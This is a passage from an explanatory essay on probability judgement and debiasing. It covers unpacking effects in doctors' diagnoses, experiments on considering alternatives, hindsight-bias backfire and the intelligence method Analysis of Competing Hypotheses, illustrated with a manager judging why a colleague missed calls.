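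Doctors show a similar effect when they judge diagnoses. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995), 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same list plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. "None of the above" got 50% on the short list. On the long list, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" covered the same possibilities but got 69% in total, and gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

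Redelmeier and colleagues then gave 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv the case of a 67-year-old man with a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year of leaving, survival for one to ten years, or survival for more than ten years. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. The physicians are very unlikely to have forgotten the other outcomes, because anyone who thinks about surviving ten years knows that one can also survive for five. Every group's average was also above the frequency in the medical literature, which is evidence that the estimates were inaccurate as well as inconsistent.

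The excess seems to come from leaving alternatives unspecified, which a list can address, rather than from a general tendency to overrate whatever one is asked about. The researchers tested this by asking some medical students for the chance that a patient would survive his stay in hospital, and others for the chance that the same patient would die there. The answers averaged 78% and 21%, adding up to 99%. With only two outcomes, there were no alternatives to lump together, and the excess disappeared.

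### When a list makes the answer worse

Support theory predicts that unpacking the alternative will lower the probability of the focal hypothesis, but the lower figure isn't necessarily nearer the truth. In another of Redelmeier and colleagues' experiments, medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. The case notes ended with the remark that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis" in one version and including sinusitis and four more serious conditions in the other. Of the students who read the short version, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% of those who read the long one. The extra names were not evidence about the patient, and we can't tell from the experiment which group was closer to the right decision.

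Probabilities may also fall when a list grows because people tend to start from equal shares and adjust too little, as Fox and Clemen (2005) argue in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*. Equal shares on the doctors' two lists would have been 33% and 17%, and the doctors gave gastroenteritis 31% and 16%. They gave "none of the above" 50% on the short list, so they weren't only dividing by the number of options. But the experiment can't distinguish doctors who remembered appendicitis from doctors who spread their percentages over more options, and only the former had a good reason to give gastroenteritis a lower probability.

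The wording of a question can have this effect even without a list. In a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich, people read part of a recommendation letter and judged a job candidate's chances. When the question suggested two outcomes, success or failure, the median answer was 40%. When it suggested a field of competing applicants, the median was 23%. Ding and Feldman repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*. They found a weaker effect in most of the judgement tasks, including the one about the job candidate. They found no consistent effect on which bets people chose.

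*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such judgements as a blend of support for an event and a prior belief in equal chances. For a list of $n$ explanations, a simple version would be

$$\hat p_i = (1-\lambda)\,p_i + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the evidence warrants and $\lambda$ is the pull towards equal shares. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2, and suppose the colleague's calendar turns out to show all three calls at three in the morning, so that the wrong calendar deserves 95%. A dutiful model adds eight far-fetched rivals that deserve 0.5% each, and a catch-all that deserves 1%. Each far-fetched rival comes out at 2.4%, which looks harmless, but together they take 19%, and the wrong calendar drops to 78%. If such conclusions really are right 95% of the time, the expected Brier score worsens from 0.048 to 0.076.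 The model has become underconfident by being thorough.

Dividing one explanation more finely than another also distorts judgment. *Fault Trees*, the original 1978 paper on the car experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, reports that a branch seemed more important when it was presented as two. In the missed-calls example, with the same $\lambda$ and before anyone has looked at the calendar, dividing the sick relative into a parent, a child and a partner gives lost interest 43% and the three relatives together 30%. Dividing lost interest into boredom, resentment and job-hunting instead gives lost interest 50% and the relative 23%. The gap between them doubles because of how the list is laid out. Redelmeier and colleagues advise comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail, which is sensible but hard to apply to motives because they have no natural units.

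Leaving out the catch-all is a different fault, and it can go unnoticed at first. Without the catch-all, the probabilities of the three named explanations of the missed calls add up to 100%, and lost interest rises only from 50% to 53%. But suppose the manager finds minutes that record the colleague's remarks in the supposedly missed calls. All three explanations assume an absence, so each makes this evidence very unlikely, say 1%. Under "anything else", which includes joining by telephone, it might be 30%. With the catch-all on the list, lost interest falls to 18% and "anything else" rises to 65%, a clear sign that a new explanation is needed. Without it, lost interest stays at 53%, because evidence that is equally unlikely under every listed explanation doesn't change their probabilities. Training can introduce the same fault if it forces a model's confidences in a few listed answers to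 sum to one.

### What a useful rival needs

The manager's two calculations also show which rivals are worth naming. Suppose a rival has base rate $b$ and the evidence has probability $f$ if that rival is true, while the judge has been using probability $c$ for the evidence under everything in the catch-all. Taking the rival out of the catch-all adds $b(f-c)$ to the total weight of the explanations. For the sick relative, this is 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.02) = 0.048, which lowers the probability of lost interest from 86% to 61%.

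A rival explanation must be both reasonably common and a good fit to the evidence to change the answer much, because the formula multiplies its base rate by its fit. A prankster who deletes the colleague's invitations would explain the absences perfectly, but if that happens to one person in 10,000, naming it moves the answer by about a tenth of a percentage point. A head cold is common but fits poorly. If 10% of people have one and 3% of those miss three calls, naming it moves the answer by less than one percentage point. The base rate has to come from a source other than the list of explanations, such as the firm's records of why people missed earlier calls. Otherwise, it will be set by the tendency to give each explanation on the list an equal share.

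Even a rival that passes both tests may not help the manager work out which explanation is true. Three missed calls have a probability of 0.5 whether the colleague has lost interest or has a sick relative, so lost interest is still twice as probable as a sick relative, as it was before the calls. She is right to be less confident, but she can't tell the two kinds of colleague apart any better unless the rival predicts something different that she can check.

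McKenzie (1998), in *Taking Into Account the Strength of an Alternative Hypothesis*, shows how easily people miss this. He invented two illnesses, puneria and zymosis, and had people learn them from patients' records. Coughing occurred in 85% of patients with either illness, so it didn't help tell them apart, but dizziness occurred in 85% of puneria patients and 15% of zymosis patients. Some participants learned by comparing the two illnesses. Others learned each illness separately, by comparing people who had it with people who didn't, and in that comparison a cough is a sign of illness. Those who learned the illnesses separately tended to neglect the rival illness when they later chose what to ask and stated their confidence, although a simple change in how McKenzie asked for their confidence made them consider it more.

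A manager probably learns what lost interest looks like by comparing bored colleagues with keen ones. Missed calls distinguish those two groups, so they feel like evidence of boredom. But an observation can be typical of an explanation and still count against it. In McKenzie's example, 60% of puneria patients and 90% of zymosis patients have a cough, so a cough makes puneria less likely even though most puneria patients have one.

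The wrong calendar is the more useful rival for the manager because it alone predicts that the colleague missed only the calls arranged from abroad. Suppose this pattern has a probability of 0.9 with a wrong calendar and 0.1 under every other explanation. If she finds it, the wrong calendar rises from 20% to 69% and lost interest falls from 50% to 19%. If she doesn't, the wrong calendar falls to 3% and lost interest rises to 60%. Either way, lost interest remains exactly twice as probable as the sick relative, and she would have to ask the colleague to change that, because the attendance record can't.

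## What happens when people are told to consider alternatives

In most experiments on support theory, the experimenters supplied the rival explanations. But a manager wondering about a colleague has to think of them herself, as does a model she asks for help. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people become less overconfident when they have to come up with their own alternatives or objections.

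### Reasons against an answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, gave 73 volunteers questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first ten questions, the volunteers chose an answer and stated a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rated how strong it was. These are the results for the 68 people who used the probability scale properly:

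| | Ordinary questions | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Overconfidence fell by 6.3 points when people listed reasons. Lower confidence accounts for 2.3 of those points and a higher share of right answers for the other 4.0, although the gain in right answers could be due to chance. If that gain is real, listing reasons improved people's answers as well as making them more cautious.

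A formula that Murphy published in 1973 divides the Brier score into parts, which helps to locate the improvement. Suppose people gave $n_b$ answers with confidence $c_b$, and a share $\bar y_b$ of those were right, while the share of right answers overall was $\bar y$. Then:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{knowledge}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_b n_b(c_b-\bar y_b)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_b n_b(\bar y_b-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}$$

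Resolution measures discrimination. It is high when the answers people are sure of are right much more often than the answers they doubt. Miscalibration fell from 0.022 to 0.005, too large a change to put down to chance. Resolution doubled from 0.009 to 0.018. That would be a step from model A towards model C in the earlier example of four models, but with so few people the increase may be due to chance.

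Everyone had answered the ordinary questions first, and the longer task might have made people try harder. Koriat and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 200 new volunteers, who chose an answer before they wrote anything. One group then wrote the best reason for their answer, another wrote the best reason against it, and the rest wrote one of each. Writing a reason for the answer made no difference, presumably because people think of such reasons anyway. Writing a reason against it improved calibration, reducing miscalibration from 0.015 to 0.009. Overconfidence in that group fell only from 7.4 to 5.2 points, which could be chance.

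The people who wrote one reason of each kind showed no reliable improvement, although they too had written a reason against. Their objections were seldom independent of the supporting reason and often just qualified it. A model that has to give pros and cons could easily do the same. For example, it might write "The colleague missed three calls, though three isn't many", which doesn't offer another explanation for the missed calls.

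People also found it hard to argue against their own answers. Eleven of the 66 volunteers who had to write reasons against them wrote only or mostly reasons in favour. The experimenters left these 11 out of the main analysis, but the improvement in calibration held when they included them.

One finding from the first experiment suggests that people became less confident in general, rather than specifically about their wrong answers. Their confidence in an answer rose with the strength of the first reason they had given for it (a correlation of 0.66) but was unrelated to the strength of the first reason against it (−0.02). Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to write objections caused the general drop, while people's confidence in one answer compared with another still depended on the reasons in favour. That would turn model A into model B. The rise in resolution is evidence against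 this explanation, and the experiment was too small to settle the question.

These were trivia questions with two answers, so a reason against one answer was a reason for the other. Behaviour can have more than two possible explanations, so evidence against one doesn't show which of the others is right. If the colleague volunteered for extra work last week, they are less likely to have lost interest, but the manager still doesn't know whether the cause was a sick relative or a wrong calendar.

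### Considering the opposite about a person

A judge can also go wrong earlier, by looking for evidence on one side only. In *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, Snyder and Swann (1978) had women choose questions for an interview. Each woman was asked to test the hypothesis that the other person was an extravert, or the hypothesis that the person was an introvert. In all four experiments, the women preferred questions that sought evidence for the hypothesis they were testing. Almost anyone who answers a question about how to liven up a party will sound outgoing, so an interview like this tends to produce the answer the interviewer expects.

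Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared two remedies for this bias in how people test their impressions of personality. One was telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The other was getting them to consider the opposite possibility, for example that a suspected extravert is an introvert. They did this both by telling people to consider it and by giving them materials that made it easier to notice. Considering the opposite corrected the bias more than the instruction to be fair did. A parallel experiment on how people weigh new evidence about social issues gave the same result. The two experiments had 150 participants in total.

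A likely reason is that people who choose one-sided questions already think they are being fair, so they see nothing to change when told to be fair. Considering the opposite is a more specific task. The manager could ask herself what she would want to know if she believed that the colleague was keen and something else had gone wrong, and she would probably want to see the calendar. If models resemble people in this respect, adding "be objective" to a prompt would do less than asking what the evidence would look like if the first explanation were false.

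The personality experiment examined how people test an impression, so we can't tell from it whether their final impressions were right or how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Extraversion also has an obvious opposite, whereas the explanation that someone has lost interest has several rivals, none of which is its obvious opposite.

### Does any alternative work?

Explaining something makes it seem more likely. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment by Ross and colleagues. People read case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or given money to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but afterwards they thought the patient was more likely to do it. Writing three fluent paragraphs on why a colleague has lost interest might affect a model in a similar way.

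Hirt and Markman tested whether explaining a second possibility undoes the effect of explaining the first, and whether the two have to be opposites. In one experiment, 307 students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter and judged how a taste for risk relates to success, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative relationship) to 13 (strongly positive). Students who explained nothing averaged 8.2. Those who explained why risk-takers might do well averaged 10.1, and those who explained why risk-takers might do badly averaged 5.9. Other students explained two of three possible relationships (positive, negative or none). They averaged between 8.2 and 8.9 whichever two they explained and in whichever order, so the second explanation didn't have to be the opposite of the first.

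In another experiment, with 548 students and a high school football match, explaining even a second version of the same outcome reduced bias. Students who explained both a narrow win and a convincing win by one team were less biased towards that team than students who explained only the convincing win. But the facts that the first group remembered still favoured that team more than the facts remembered by students who had explained nothing. So people's judgement can become more balanced while the evidence they recall stays skewed.

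An implausible alternative didn't work. Hirt and Markman asked 115 baseball fans for the probability that the Montreal Expos would win their division in 1993:

| What the fans had explained | Average probability of a Montreal win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| Montreal winning | 69% |
| Montreal, then St. Louis | 45% |
| Montreal, then Chicago | 51% |
| Montreal, then another team of their choice | 45% |
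| Montreal, then Florida (a new team with hardly any chance) | 64% |

Explaining a plausible rival also seems to have made the fans think of others. St. Louis and Chicago didn't reliably rank higher among fans who had explained them, but Philadelphia rose from an average place of 3.2 among fans who had explained only Montreal to about 2.0 among those who had also explained a plausible rival, although few of them had explained a Philadelphia win. Philadelphia was leading the division at the time and went on to win it.

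Considering a far-fetched alternative can even strengthen the first belief. Hirt, Kardes and Markman (2004), in *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives*, repeated the experiment with basketball. Students who explained how Portland could win the title, and then how the Los Angeles Clippers, a consistently awful team, could win it, thought Portland more likely to win than students who had explained only a Portland win. Under Bayes' rule, a far-fetched alternative should make almost no difference. The students apparently took the Clippers' weakness as a sign that Portland had no serious rivals.

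The experimenters created the bias by making people explain one outcome, and a second explanation only returned people to about where they would have been without either. The firefighters' records showed no relationship between risk and success, so the accurate rating was 7. Students who explained nothing gave higher ratings than that, and so did students who gave two explanations. The second explanation removed the bias that the first had added but not the belief that the students already held. By analogy, explaining a rival could undo the effect of a long account of the focal hypothesis without correcting the model's first impression. Explaining the focal hypothesis more briefly might work just as well.

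### When a longer search strengthens the first belief

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, suspected that people could try too hard to think of alternatives. They studied hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, once we know an outcome, that it was always likely. In their study, 56 students read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. These students then listed either two or ten ways the war could have gone differently, and estimated how probable the other outcome had been.

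Students who didn't know the outcome gave an average of 55%. Those who listed two alternatives gave 45%, and those who had to list ten gave 24%, though they managed fewer than seven on average. In a second experiment, 79 students estimated the probability of the outcome they had read about. The averages were 58% for those who listed nothing, 54% for those who listed two alternatives and 68% for those who had to list ten, compared with 48% for students who didn't know who had won. Asking for ten alternatives made the estimates worse, and asking for two didn't clearly improve them, since 54% is not reliably lower than 58%.

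The researchers' explanation is that people take difficulty in thinking of examples as a sign that few exist. Students who struggled to find ten ways for the losing side to win seem to have concluded that there weren't many. This inference is normally sensible, because common things come to mind more easily than rare ones. But finding ten of almost anything is hard, so here the difficulty came from the number requested.

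The tenth idea may also be worse than the second, and a list that ends with weak ideas may be less convincing. *Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight* (Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues, 2007) gives several reasons to doubt that this fully explains the backfire. People who only read somebody else's arguments are swayed more by a long list than by a short one, which wouldn't happen if the extra arguments were worthless. In one experiment in *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, furrowing the brow, which gives a feeling of effort, produced the backfire even though everybody listed five alternatives.

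The backfire also went away when people had another explanation for the difficulty. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed 12 ways a football game or the 2000 American presidential election could have gone differently. Those who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge didn't show the increased hindsight bias. But Schwarz and colleagues report that they erred in the opposite direction. The day before the election, they had predicted that Al Gore would win the popular vote by 4.7 points. Five weeks later, after listing ways he could have won, they recalled having predicted 7.5 points.

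Sanna wrote or co-wrote most of these papers. He resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012 after another researcher questioned data in some of his work, and journals retracted several of his papers. Results from other groups therefore deserve more weight here.

Two of these support the effect, at least in part. *Belief Perseverance* studies people who keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. Its participants read about an outcome, gave reasons for a different one and then learned that the report was untrue. Those who had listed many reasons for the alternative believed more in the reported outcome than those who had listed few, and more than people in the standard version of the experiment. Schwarz and colleagues describe a 2006 study in which Kadous and colleagues asked professional market analysts for two or 12 ways a company's plans might fail. Listing two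 reduced the analysts' optimism, while listing 12 neither reduced nor increased it.

Not everyone reacts to difficulty in this way. Hirt and colleagues had some students name either two or eight football teams that could beat the favourite to a title, or two or eight television comedies that could beat *M\*A\*S\*H* to an award. Students with little need for structure, who were comfortable with ambiguity and didn't insist on simple answers, gave the favourite a lower chance after naming two rivals than after naming eight. Students with a high need for structure gave it a lower chance after naming eight, apparently because they went by the number of rivals rather than by how hard it was to think of them.

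### Could the backfire happen in a model?

This mechanism depends on feeling that a task is difficult, and language models aren't known to feel effort. A model computes the words of a tenth explanation in much the same way as the words of a second. If that feeling is what matters, asking a model for ten rival explanations shouldn't strengthen its first belief the way it does in people.

A model that has written a list may be more like someone reading another person's list than someone who wrote their own, because the explanations become part of the text it works from. People who only read a list are swayed more when it is longer. This suggests that the risk with models is the opposite one, that a long list will lower their confidence in a well-supported explanation too far, as the pull towards equal shares does in people. The manager who gets the model's reply also only reads the list. Ten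 explanations for three missed calls may impress her more than they should, because she did none of the work of finding them.

However, difficulty can leave traces in the text. If a model has to give ten explanations and only four are reasonable, the last six will be far-fetched, and a model that learned from human writing could treat them as a sign that nothing better exists. That would resemble the effect of the Clippers without requiring any feeling. One could test this by giving a model lists of explanations and varying their length and plausibility separately. Having one copy of the model write the lists and a fresh copy judge from them would help separate the effect of writing a list from the effect of reading it. Until somebody runs such a test, it seems wise to ask for plausible explanations rather than a fixed number.

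### Do people neglect other causes in the first place?

Telling people to consider alternatives makes sense only if they would otherwise neglect them. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2010), in *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that people neglect other causes when they predict but not when they diagnose. Predicting means reasoning from a cause to an effect, for instance from a patient's depression to the chance that she will be lethargic. Diagnosing means reasoning from the effect back to the cause, for instance judging how likely a lethargic patient is to be depressed. The pattern appeared among medical professionals judging psychiatric cases and among undergraduates in two further experiments, one of which was about people's goals and actions.

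Working out why a colleague missed three calls is diagnostic reasoning, which goes from an effect to its cause. If people already allow for other causes when they reason this way, there is less error for a prompt to list rival explanations to correct.

But the evidence on support theory also includes diagnostic judgements. The people who overestimated how likely the embezzlement suspects were to be guilty were reasoning from clues back to a culprit, and the doctors who thought gastroenteritis less likely when it appeared on a longer list were reasoning from symptoms back to a cause. These results are consistent with the findings of Fernbach and colleagues if people who diagnose give other causes some weight, but not enough.

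Neglecting other causes when predicting a symptom also has a different effect from the overconfidence that concerns the manager. A depressed patient may be lethargic because of her depression, but she may also have slept badly or started a new medicine. Somebody who forgets these other causes will underestimate how likely she is to be lethargic.

Leaving other causes out of a prediction can still cause overconfidence if the prediction enters a calculation with Bayes' rule. The manager predicted that somebody who was still interested would miss three calls only 2% of the time. She left out other causes of missed calls, so she became too sure that the person had lost interest. If Fernbach and colleagues are right, people may do worse when they break a diagnosis into predictions than when they ask what the cause was. A prompt that makes a model estimate how likely the evidence is under "any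 other explanation" could have the same problem. Having the model name the main rival explanations first would reduce it.

### Naming a suspect too early

Committing early to one explanation of someone's behaviour can do great harm in a criminal investigation. *The Butler Did It, of Course!*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, summarises two experiments by O'Brien and Ellsworth. People read a mock police file about a murder and, halfway through, said who they thought had done it. Nearly all named the obvious suspect. The second half of the file contained stronger evidence against somebody else, but after reading it they still tended to suspect the first person. In the second experiment, people also had to think of reasons why their suspect might be innocent, and this reduced the bias.

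Arguing against the first suspect helped here. Naming further suspects is a different exercise, and this result is not evidence that it would also help. The Innocence Project (2017), which works on wrongful convictions, takes only the first exercise from O'Brien in its list of possible remedies. It recommends considering counter-arguments and evidence that points away from the suspect.

Naming more suspects may reduce bias less than raising objections to the first one, because an investigator can add two names to a page without weakening the case against the first suspect. In Hirt and Markman's experiments, an alternative did reduce bias, but people had to explain how it could come about, which takes more thought than naming it. They also mention a 1994 experiment by Koehler, in which people who generated their own hypotheses before making predictions considered more alternatives and were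 less overconfident than people who only evaluated a hypothesis they were given. So a list may be more useful before a judge has settled on an answer, and objections afterwards. No single experiment here compares all of these approaches, so the idea needs a direct test.

For a model, this would mean asking for rival explanations before it names the most likely one. If the user or the model has already stated a suspicion, it would be better to ask for the strongest case against it. But the order may matter less than this suggests. In a further test, Koriat and colleagues asked 44 people for a reason on each side before they chose an answer, and calibration didn't improve. The researchers point out that participants could have silently chosen an answer before writing the reasons.

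The purpose of a judgement also affects it. *A Recipe for Bias* (O'Brien, 2009) reports two experiments in which people read a homicide file knowing their work would be assessed. Those who expected to be assessed on how well they could persuade others of a suspect's guilt themselves found the evidence against that suspect more compelling than the other participants did. O'Brien was concerned with prosecutors, but a manager writing a formal warning is also building a case. If she asks a model to help her write it, neither she nor the model is likely to consider innocent explanations thoroughly.

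*Let's find the evidence* (2010) describes three studies of whether people who have read a criminal case prefer lines of inquiry that would confirm a suspect's guilt to those that could support another scenario or rule one out. This preference is useful to measure in models too, because a model could list four rival explanations and then recommend only checks that bear on its leading explanation, which a count of the rivals wouldn't reveal.

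Like students, police officers are prone to these biases, but few studies have tested a remedy on officers. The Innocence Project also calls for more studies on whether the proposed remedies work.

### Training that lasts

An instruction to consider alternatives works only while people remember to follow it, so it matters whether the habit carries over to judgements where nobody asks for it. Hirt and colleagues found that it can, for a short time and in some people. Students with little need for structure gave Portland a lower chance of winning its basketball division after naming two rivals to the television comedy *M\*A\*S\*H* than after naming eight. Students with a high need for structure showed no transfer. Hirt and colleagues also describe an experiment on judging people, published by Galinsky and Moskowitz in 2000. Participants who had read about somebody who almost won or almost lost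 a trip to Hawaii by changing seats at a concert were then better at testing a hypothesis about a person's character, which required seeing that questions that could disconfirm the hypothesis are informative too.

The best evidence for longer-lasting effects comes from training with practice and feedback. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) tested computer games and videos that taught people about several biases, including favouring evidence for what one already believes and explaining other people's behaviour by their character when the circumstances would explain it. A single session reduced these biases, and part of the effect remained at least two months later. The games, which gave players practice and personal feedback, worked better than the videos.

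People in those tests might have guessed that somebody was looking for bias. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether trained people would reason differently when nothing reminded them of the training. They gave one training session to 290 graduate students in three professional programmes. During their courses, the students also had to solve a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Nobody told them that the case was connected to the training. Because of the timetable, some students had the training before the case and others after it.

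The worse option in the case was tempting because it fitted students' first hypothesis. Students who had already been trained were 29% less likely to pick it than students who hadn't. The trained students' written answers suggested that they had done less one-sided testing of that hypothesis, which was the aim of the training.

This is stronger evidence than most of the laboratory results, because the students were doing ordinary coursework. It still rests on one case with one better answer, and the timetable, not random assignment, determined who was trained first. The 29% is a relative figure, so it doesn't mean that 29 in 100 students changed their choice. The study found that training led students to choose better courses of action, but it didn't measure calibration, so a student could have made the right choice and still been far too sure of it.

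The training also did much more than tell people to list alternatives. It taught them what the bias was and let them practise, with feedback on their mistakes. To give that feedback, someone had to know what the mistakes were. This is easy in a game with a designed solution, but much harder when judging why a real colleague stopped joining calls.

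## Scoring evidence against every hypothesis: the method from intelligence analysis

Someone who has thought of several explanations still has to work out what the evidence means for each. Intelligence agencies teach a procedure for this, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in which an analyst scores every piece of evidence against every hypothesis in a table. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised it to stop his colleagues from settling on a favourite explanation and then overweighting the evidence for it. Methods of this kind became a standard part of analysts' training after the attacks of September 11 and the invasion of Iraq, which reviewers attributed partly to intelligence failures. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) point out in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that an American government handbook calls ACH "highly effective" but cites no evidence for this.

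### The eight steps

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes the version of the method that a group of British analysts learned. The analyst first lists all the hypotheses, no two of which can both be true. The analyst then lists the evidence, including assumptions and the absence of things one would expect to see if a hypothesis were true.

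The third step is to draw the table, with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Working along one row at a time, the analyst marks the evidence as consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) with each hypothesis, or as not applicable (N), and doubles the letter if the evidence is particularly compelling. For the colleague who missed three video calls, the manager's table might look like this, with some invented evidence:

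| Evidence | Lost interest | Sick relative | Wrong calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed three calls in a fortnight | C | C | C |
| Joined every call arranged by the local office | I | I | CC |
| Volunteered for extra work last week | II | I | N |
| Left early twice last week | C | CC | N |

In the fourth step, the analyst deletes evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart. That includes the missed calls themselves, which fit all three explanations. The analyst also adds any new hypothesis that the evidence has suggested.

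The fifth step is to add up the inconsistent ratings for each hypothesis, counting 1 for I and 2 for II. Consistent ratings add nothing to the total. The hypothesis with the lowest total is the most likely, so the wrong calendar comes first with 0, followed by the sick relative with 2 and lost interest with 3. Some versions adjust each rating for how credible and relevant the evidence is.

The analyst then checks whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items of evidence were wrong or misleading, reports how likely each hypothesis is, and lists future events that would support or undermine the conclusion. The manager could note that the wrong-calendar explanation will become less likely if the colleague misses a call arranged by the local office.

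Filling in the table row by row makes a person consider every hypothesis before moving on to the next piece of evidence. This helps because people can otherwise overlook rival explanations. In McKenzie's experiment with two invented illnesses, people who had learned about each illness separately tended to neglect the rival one.

### What the count leaves out

Counting only the inconsistent evidence resembles Karl Popper's argument that observations can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But as Mandel and colleagues note, few hypotheses in intelligence work can be refuted by a single observation. The same is true of hypotheses about motives. For example, someone who has lost interest in a project may still volunteer for extra work.

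They illustrate the problem with two hypotheses and five pieces of evidence, rated from 2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent). The first hypothesis gets {2, 2, 2, 2, −2} and the second gets {0, 0, 1, 0, −1}. Under ACH, the first scores −2 and the second −1, so the second counts as more likely, even though four of the five items strongly fit the first and only one fits the second.

How serious this is depends on what the ratings mean, which ACH doesn't define. Suppose that ratings of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 mean that an item of evidence has a probability of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% if the hypothesis is true, and that the five items are independent. Together, the items then have a probability of 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 0.066, under the first hypothesis and 0.5³ × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.026, under the second, so they favour the first by 2.5 to 1. If −2 meant a probability of 1%, however, they would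 favour the second by 4 to 1. ACH therefore gets the order right if the contrary item nearly refutes the first hypothesis.

Logarithms show more exactly where the count goes wrong, because they turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. For independent pieces of evidence $e_1, e_2, \dots$:

$$\log_2 P(H_i \mid E) = \log_2 P(H_i) + \sum_k \log_2 P(e_k \mid H_i) - \log_2 P(E)$$

The last term is the same for every hypothesis, so it doesn't affect their order. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a correct score also consists entirely of penalties, and in this respect Heuer's rule is less strange than it looks. Evidence lowers a hypothesis's score by 0.15 points if the hypothesis makes it 90% likely, by 1 point if 50% likely, and by 3.3 points if 10% likely. In the example, the first hypothesis loses 3.9 points and the second loses 5.3. ACH has no penalty for neutral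 items, so a hypothesis that didn't predict the evidence does as well as one that did. ACH also leaves out the first term on the right, the base rate.

The ratings are coarse as well, and analysts may use them differently. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count weakly against hypothesis A and that three items count more strongly against B. All three give A a score of −5. One of them readily uses −2 and gives B −6, another gives it −5, and the third, who seldom uses −2, gives it −3. The first analyst therefore favours A, the second has a tie and the third favours B, although they read the evidence in much the same way. (The paper gives the first and third results the wrong way round, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

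### Which tribe does the detainee belong to?

The best test of ACH on working analysts is an experiment reported in separate papers by Mandel and colleagues and by Dhami and colleagues. Fifty analysts with an average of 14 months' experience took part, all from a British intelligence organisation. Half, chosen at random, had a half-day of training in ACH and then used it. The others had the training after the experiment.

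The analysts read about a man captured in an invented region called Zuma and had to judge which of four tribes he belonged to. They knew how large each tribe was and had 12 facts about him, along with how common each characteristic was in each tribe. For example, he was under 40, like 90% of the Conda and Dengo but only 10% of the Acanda and Bango. A truth serum meant that they could rely on his answers. The table below works through the published figures, treating the 12 facts as independent within each tribe, as the researchers did:

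| Tribe | Share of population | Chance of all 12 facts, per million | Probability without base rates | Probability with base rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda (hostile) | 5% | 9.3 | 36% | 8% |
| Bango (friendly) | 20% | 4.1 | 16% | 15% |
| Conda (hostile) | 30% | 8.5 | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo (friendly) | 45% | 3.8 | 15% | 31% |

The man fits the Acanda slightly better than the Conda, but there are six times as many Conda. An analyst who ignores the base rates will rank the Acanda first, although the chance that the man is Acanda is only 8%. The probability that the man belongs to a hostile tribe also rises, from 54% to 69%.

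Following ACH strictly doesn't identify any tribe. Suppose an analyst marks a fact as inconsistent with a tribe if it is true of 25% of the tribe's members, and as highly inconsistent if it is true of only 10%. Every tribe then scores 7. If the analyst also marks facts that are true of 40% as inconsistent, the Dengo score 9 and come last, although they are the second most likely tribe.

Deleting evidence can break the tie. The man has a job and doesn't have high social status. Both facts are unusual in all four tribes, so an analyst might reasonably delete them as unhelpful. The Conda and Dengo would then score 3 and the Acanda and Bango 5. This is closer to the truth, but only because deleting the two facts happens to compensate for leaving out the base rates. Both facts are real evidence, since each is 2.5 times as common among the Acanda and Bango as among the other two tribes.

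### What the analysts concluded

The two groups did about equally badly. Some of the totals below are smaller than 25 because not every analyst in the control group gave a usable answer.

| | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Ranked all four tribes correctly | 1 of 25 | 2 of 16 |
| Ranked some tribes as equally likely | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
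| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |

An analyst who guessed would have picked the right tribe one time in four. More of the control group used the base rates, but this didn't lead to more correct choices. Base rates alone point to the Dengo, so to choose correctly an analyst also had to combine them properly with the 12 facts.

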